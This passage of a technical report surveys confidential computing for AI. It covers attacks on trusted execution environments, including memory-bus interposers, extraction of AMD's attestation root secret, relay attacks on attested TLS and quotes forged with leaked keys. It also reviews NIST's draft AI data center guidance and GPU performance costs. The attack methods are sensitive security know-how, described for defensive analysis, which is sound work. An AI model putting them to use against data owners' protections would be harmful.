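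Schneier on Security objected that secure enclaves are supposed to defend against physical access. The objection is right under the Consortium's threat model. WireTap and TEE.fail monitor the bus, which the Consortium puts in scope, and a budget of $1,000 makes such an attack economically viable against almost anything worth protecting. Battering RAM is a less clear case because it alters and replays memory, which falls in the Consortium's gray area. The chipmakers never promised to stop any of these attacks, but a customer who knows only that a product offers "confidential computing" cannot tell which threat model applies.

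### Attacks that need only software

A remote intruder can't install an interposer, but may be able to take over the hypervisor or the server's firmware. Under every threat model above, a TEE should withstand such a takeover.

Some AMD processors fail this test. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind attestation from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host and the ability to change its stored firmware, but not physical access to the machine. An intruder can sometimes gain the required access through a server's remote-management system.

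AMD's design was meant to limit the damage from old, vulnerable firmware. In simplified form, the processor derives the signing secret for firmware version *v* by hashing a root secret *s* repeatedly:

$$s_v = H^{255-v}(s)$$

The exponent is the number of times the hash is applied. Version 12's secret is a value hashed 243 times, and version 10's is the same value hashed 245 times. Someone with version 12's secret can hash it twice to get version 10's, but nobody can run the hash backward. So breaking old firmware should not help an attacker impersonate a newer version.

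Shen and Qin got around this by using a flaw in old firmware to obtain the root secret, *s*. An attacker who has *s* can calculate the value for every firmware version and sign a report that falsely shows the latest one. A customer who insisted on updated firmware would accept the forgery. AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack and issued a security brief in May 2026.

Other software attacks expose less. In its reply to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel acknowledges that a malicious cloud host may be able to infer data from how a program in a TDX virtual machine uses memory. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. That could be a lot of work for AI developers. For example, a language model looks up each piece of a prompt in a table, so a host that could see which part of the table the model read might learn something about the prompt.

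AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw that lets an administrator interfere with protected virtual machines on some newer processors. AMD has released or scheduled updates for it. Vendors respond differently to software attacks than to interposers. With software attacks, they accept responsibility for some of the problem, and customers can usually do something about it.

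### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Attackers don't always have to forge attestation. The hospital would probably send its records over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. In attested TLS, the server also presents attestation evidence, usually during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. This evidence shows the hospital that a genuine TEE exists somewhere, but the hospital also needs to know that its connection ends inside that TEE. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that, for AI services, a valid server identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different machines.

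In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the hospital and a genuine TEE and passes the TEE's evidence to the hospital. The hospital checks the evidence, finds nothing wrong and encrypts its records for the attacker. In the related diversion attack, the attacker redirects the hospital's connection to a compromised machine.

Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. All seven were vulnerable to relay attacks. The results depend on which of the connection's keys the evidence is tied to:

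| Evidence tied to | Four methods, including those in products | Three other methods | Sardar's proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret both sides first agree on | No | Yes | Yes |
| The keys that encrypt the handshake | No | No | Yes |
| The keys that encrypt the actual data | No | No | No |

The property in the last row is the one that protects patient records. Sardar believes that attestation after the handshake can achieve it, and urges developers to switch to that approach.

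The access an attacker needs depends on what the evidence is tied to. Slides by Sardar (2026) show that when it is tied only to a random number from the client, the attacker can forward the number to a genuine machine. Stronger methods also tie the evidence to the server's public key, so the attacker needs the matching private key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry on the resulting vulnerability, getting that key takes physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. This is compatible with Sardar's description of the flaw as exploitable "even without physical access", because side-channel attacks and software bugs can expose keys remotely. There is no equipment cost to compare with the price of an interposer.

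The affected products include Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both TDX and SEV-SNP. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no known exploitation in March. Sardar also lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's private AI processing as affected. Edgeless published a security advisory in July, but the disclosure timeline contains no acknowledgment from Meta.

The Consortium's own attestation group had adopted a demonstration of attested TLS that used one of the vulnerable methods. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project declared its code vulnerable on July 17, 2026, and archived it five days later.

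Vendors have mostly accepted the finding. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* describes the flaw and the limits of the company's own design. Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the problem lies in one way of connecting attestation to TLS and leaves the hardware root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative design, but the technical point is sound. Developers can fix this flaw by replacing the protocol, but fixing deterministic memory encryption requires a new processor.

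Sardar makes a weaker argument from severity scores. The relay flaw has a score of 7.5 out of 10, the highest in a list of confidential computing vulnerabilities, and Sardar concludes that attested TLS is one of the field's weakest links. But the same list includes WireTap and TEE.fail with no score. The vendors had put them out of scope, so the missing scores are little evidence of how much damage the attacks could do.

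Relay attacks are less of a threat to the model key in 8320E because the broker's reply is useless without the workload's private key. The draft does not give the hospital's records this protection.

### What a leaked attestation key does to key release

An attacker with a leaked attestation key can forge a quote without the real workload. The attacker writes a false quote that describes a properly protected machine, inserts their own public key and signs it. The signature would pass the verifier's check, and the values in the quote would match the ones the broker requires. The broker would then encrypt the model's key for the attacker, unless the key management system blocked this step.

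Closing the gaps in 8320E's printed policy would not prevent this, because the forger can fill in whatever values the broker requires. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects attestation systems to reject keys from compromised hardware, but they can do so only after someone discovers that a key has leaked.

This also blurs the distinction between a dishonest operator and a remote intruder. To read a hospital's data directly from memory, an attacker has to tap the server that is processing it, which is easier for the operator. But forging a quote requires only a key from any machine the policy accepts, which in 8320E means any TDX machine. A remote intruder could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use it against a distant broker.

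One defense is to accept only particular machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving individual processors known to be in secure locations, or verifying that a machine is in a trusted cloud. They say several blockchain projects are adopting such checks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes requiring proof of which organization holds the machine. This would also counter relay attacks if that organization keeps attackers away from its hardware.

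These defenses change whom the data owner has to trust. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a data owner must trust at least two parties: the maker of the hardware and whoever is responsible for the code in the TEE. Because of the bus attacks, the owner must also trust whoever physically controls the server. A hospital using a large cloud provider may find that acceptable, since the provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. Physical security is much less help to a company that sends its encrypted model to run on a customer's own servers, because the customer controls access to them and is the party most likely to copy the model.

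## NIST guidance in US plans for AI data centers

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The standards are meant to ensure that data centers where the military and intelligence agencies will run AI on sensitive data can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, lists the bodies in charge of this work: the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They are to work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research centers.

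The provision has no deadline and doesn't specify what the standards should contain. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the plan is not formally binding, so it doesn't require any agency to act.

On July 27, 2026, NIST released a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which cites this provision. It identifies threats to AI data centers and suggests basic protections. Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division and Tomlinson at CAISI. NIST took comments on the draft until September 25.

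The draft covers AI data centers in general, including commercial ones, but it may not apply to the facilities in the plan's provision, because NIST guidelines don't apply to national security systems "without the express approval of appropriate federal officials". The defense and intelligence agencies would have to adopt the guidance themselves or write their own.

### What draft SP 800-239 covers

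The draft builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, or high-performance computing (HPC). Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223), divided a supercomputer into four zones. Guo and Tomlinson use the same zones for an AI data center:

- **Access:** users and administrators log in here, and an AI gateway passes outside requests to the models.
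- **Management:** administrators configure and monitor the machines from here.
- **Computing:** graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators train and run the models.
- **Data storage:** this zone holds training data and finished models.

Guo and Tomlinson then go through 14 threats and challenges, from malicious prompts to defective chips that make arithmetic errors. They rank attacks on firmware among the most serious, for the reasons that IR 8320 gives. They pay particular attention to the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely. It can change start-up settings and install firmware without involving the server's operating system, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to plant malware in the start-up firmware.

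Accelerators have their own security problems. If a GPU's memory isn't properly cleared after a job, the next customer may be able to read the leftover data. Researchers have also used Rowhammer attacks, which corrupt memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to alter AI models and make them much less accurate.

Sharing hardware creates what the draft calls a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators want protection from malicious code that customers might run. The hospital, model developer and cloud provider in the earlier examples face this dilemma.

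The draft leaves out the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel, all of which a related NIST effort will cover. It does discuss supply-chain and insider threats, but only from the computing side. This is a sensible way to divide a huge subject, but it means the draft offers no advice on guarding the server room, which is the main defense against the memory-bus attacks on TEEs.

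### What it says about hardware security

Section 4.3 covers hardware roots of trust and confidential computing in about a page. It begins with zero trust, the principle that a system should keep checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It then describes the two hardware technologies as ways to build trust.

Guo and Tomlinson define a hardware root of trust as an "immutable security component", such as a TPM or a secure enclave. They say it verifies software before it runs, protects keys and establishes a chain of trust, and they call it effective against firmware attacks. They describe confidential computing as processing data in a hardware-based TEE, which "ensures that data remains encrypted and isolated from unauthorized access", even by the data center's operator. They conclude that organizations can combine these technologies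 with zero trust to balance security and privacy with high performance.

This is a fair introduction, but parts of it are misleading. A TPM stores measurements but doesn't check software before it runs. "Ensures" is also much stronger than IR 8320's "at less risk", and attacks such as TEE.fail show that the stronger claim is wrong.

Section 4.3's bigger omission is attestation, which key release depends on. NIST has published hundreds of pages on this subject, but none of the draft's 50 references is to the IR 8320 series. The series includes IR 8320E, which came out two months before the draft and demonstrates key release for an AI model. A few citations in the final version would fix this.

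Some of the draft's recommendations also conflict with each other. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' queries and the model's responses to catch people who try to copy a model by querying it, but confidential computing is supposed to hide that data from the operator. The model's owner could keep the logs inside the TEE, or users could agree to some monitoring, but the draft doesn't discuss who should be able to see which data.

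### What is binding today

NIST writes guidelines for federal information systems under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Companies may use SP 800-239 voluntarily. Its current version analyzes threats and suggests solutions but doesn't set specific controls, so it contains little to comply with.

SP 800-53 is NIST's main catalog of security measures, called controls. SP 800-53B groups these controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and an overlay adapts a baseline to one type of system. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234; Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls for supercomputers. NIST finalized it in May 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on it for future AI data center guidelines.

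Voluntary NIST publications can become binding when the government writes them into contracts. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), contractors have to implement SP 800-53 under federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for government use. Some purchases also require SP 800-161, on supply-chain security. Wiley Rein expects that SP 800-239 could also become a contract requirement once NIST finalizes it.

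| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Final | Binding on many federal contractors |
| SP 800-223 | Final, February 2024 | Guidance on supercomputers |
| SP 800-234 | Final, May 2026 | Guidance on supercomputers, ready for agencies to adopt |
| SP 800-239 | Draft, July 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
| Standards for high-security AI data centers | Recommended in the AI Action Plan | None yet |

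A cloud company that sells to federal agencies already must meet security controls, while an AI developer with its own data center and no federal contracts has no duties under these documents. Neither the plan's provision nor SP 800-239 requires anyone to use a TEE for AI. For that to change, NIST would probably have to turn its analysis into specific controls, and agencies would then have to put them in their contracts.

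### Confidential computing on GPUs

The diabetes model in IR 8320E could run entirely inside a CPU's TEE. With a large language model, the weights and the users' prompts have to leave the CPU for the GPUs. Protecting them takes three additions to the CPU's TEE:

- The GPU needs its own TEE and must produce its own attestation report.
- The hardware or its drivers must encrypt the link between the CPU and the GPU.
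- If the model is spread over several GPUs, the links among them need encryption too.

The customer then has to check evidence from the CPU and the GPU and, because of attacks like TEE.fail, confirm that both pieces come from the same machine.

Nvidia already sells GPUs that support confidential computing. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, and notes that Microsoft Azure rents out confidential machines with such GPUs. The design treats everything within the GPU's package, including its memory, as trusted and encrypts data that leaves the package.

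Estimates of how much confidential computing slows AI models vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent when running language models on H100s, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. Output fell 15 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 18 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model, from 994 to 820.

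Those are drops of 15 and 17 percent. Wang and colleagues report them as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the lower, confidential figure. Their percentages are useful for planning because an operator would need 17.7 percent more confidential capacity to match the smaller model's ordinary output. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests, so a test under light load could make the drop look too small.

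Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain much of the variation. They ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. One large cost comes from the instructions that the CPU sends to start each calculation on the GPU. An instruction takes 3.45 microseconds to send without protection and 15.7 with it. One common program sends about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which adds

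$$185 \times (15.7 - 3.45)\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.3\ \text{ms}$$

to a step that otherwise takes 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions so that the CPU sends them together removes most of this. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

The software also slows down when it has to wait for each new token to travel back to the CPU. On one GPU, this wait reduced the output of unmodified software by 34 to 39 percent. After Asad and Grunseid patched the software, the loss in a similar setup was usually around 1 percent or less.

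Encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. For a model with 229 billion parameters, it reduced performance by about 3 percent on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four when answers were 2,048 tokens long. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was 14 percent, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and that delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. A hospital that wanted brief answers about long records might therefore see a larger loss than the 3 percent measured with long answers.

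With protection, training took 11 to 13 percent longer with 16-bit numbers and 24 percent longer with the 8-bit format FP8. Asad and Grunseid leave the FP8 figure out of their headline range, although Guo and Tomlinson say AI data centers increasingly use FP8. In this test FP8 was slower than the 16-bit format even without protection, so the setup may not be typical.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. Their controlled comparisons and detailed settings make the results fairly credible, and they report many unflattering ones. They didn't test whether the protection works or measure how long attestation takes.

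Lee and colleagues had reached a much gloomier result for training. Before each update to the model, the GPUs combine their results in a series of exchanges, and each exchange requires several rounds of encryption and decryption. With *k* exchanges and *n* GPUs, the number of cryptographic operations is

$$4k(n-1)$$

For the language model GPT-2 XL on four GPUs, with 142 exchanges, this comes to 1,704 operations per update. Training took almost 42 times as long with protection as without it. Combining the exchanges into fewer, larger ones reduced this to about three times.

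But Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with their own software, because Nvidia had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs. They checked the imitation against only one real H100, so the check didn't cover the links between GPUs. The B200 results suggest that the imitation made protected training look far slower than it is on newer hardware, though the two studies used different models and ways of dividing the work.

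| Study | Hardware | Task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, imitated encryption | Training | 8.7 times as long on average before tuning |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running language models | 15–17% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Running a tuned model, long answers | 1.5–3% less output |
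| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 11–24% longer |

The B200 measurements cover only one server, while Guo and Tomlinson describe data centers that connect tens of thousands of accelerators. Those data centers rely on remote direct memory access, which lets network cards move data straight into and out of GPU memory. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks these direct transfers on the B200 system, so data going to another server must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make work across servers harder but didn't measure the effect. A newer standard for connecting devices securely to a TEE could restore direct transfers, but their system doesn't support it yet.

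### Outside assessments and objections

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train the most advanced models. It concluded that the standards remain useful but were not designed for AI training. For example, many defenses inspect traffic entering or leaving a data center, whereas most training traffic moves between machines inside it.

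The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis came out five months before SP 800-239, and both identify management controllers and firmware as dangers. They differ on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The foundation treats a checkpoint as a portable copy of the model that needs strong access controls, while SP 800-239 discusses checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from hardware failures. The foundation also recommends starting from the high-impact baseline, while NIST's supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate one. The high baseline seems the better fit if the attackers are foreign intelligence services.

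The think tank analyzes only data centers with a single owner and user. Confidential computing is less useful there because the model's owner also controls the servers. It could still protect a model from some administrators, but firmware checks and secure management networks probably matter more.

*Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in the research organization RAND's AI security guide, connects confidential computing to seven of the guide's controls. It lists products from Intel, AMD, Arm and several cloud providers, but none from Nvidia. It also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The interposer attacks contradict this. The page's account of attestation includes documents about a model's fairness and approved uses, which don't help a customer decide whether to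 send a key to a server.

NIST also asked for outside views at two workshops in 2026. In January, participants from industry, academia and government discussed secure hardware. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists their five priorities: common standards (including guidance for AI hardware), security throughout a chip's life (including attestation), supply-chain security, better testing, and worker training. The full report, *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (IR 8615; Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026), suggests that procurement requirements and pilot programs could reduce the economic barriers to secure hardware.

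NIST scheduled the other workshop, on AI data centers, for July 22 and 23, just before it released SP 800-239. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the organizers came from NIST and a supercomputing program of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The agenda included power systems, construction and personnel, which the draft leaves out.

In August, with the comment period still open, NIST's page for the draft showed no comments from AI developers, cloud companies or the Consortium. Wiley Rein encourages companies to ask for flexibility. It points out that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but puts more of the burden on operators, and it wants measures that are practical at scale. The firm helps clients submit comments to NIST, so it has a commercial reason to encourage them. Still, its concern about the burden on operators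 is reasonable, because an operator can't fix a flaw in a customer's program or add a TEE to a GPU that was made without one.

Cost is also a serious objection. A developer training a model on 10,000 GPUs would need roughly 1,100 to 1,300 more to finish on time if the 11 to 13 percent slowdown held at that scale. Confidential mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to diagnose slow GPUs, because those tools could leak protected data. These drawbacks are easier to justify when a hospital or model developer has to use somebody else's servers than when a company trains its own model in its own building. A rule requiring confidential computing in both cases would impose the same drawbacks on the second company, even though it would mainly be protecting the company's data from the company itself.
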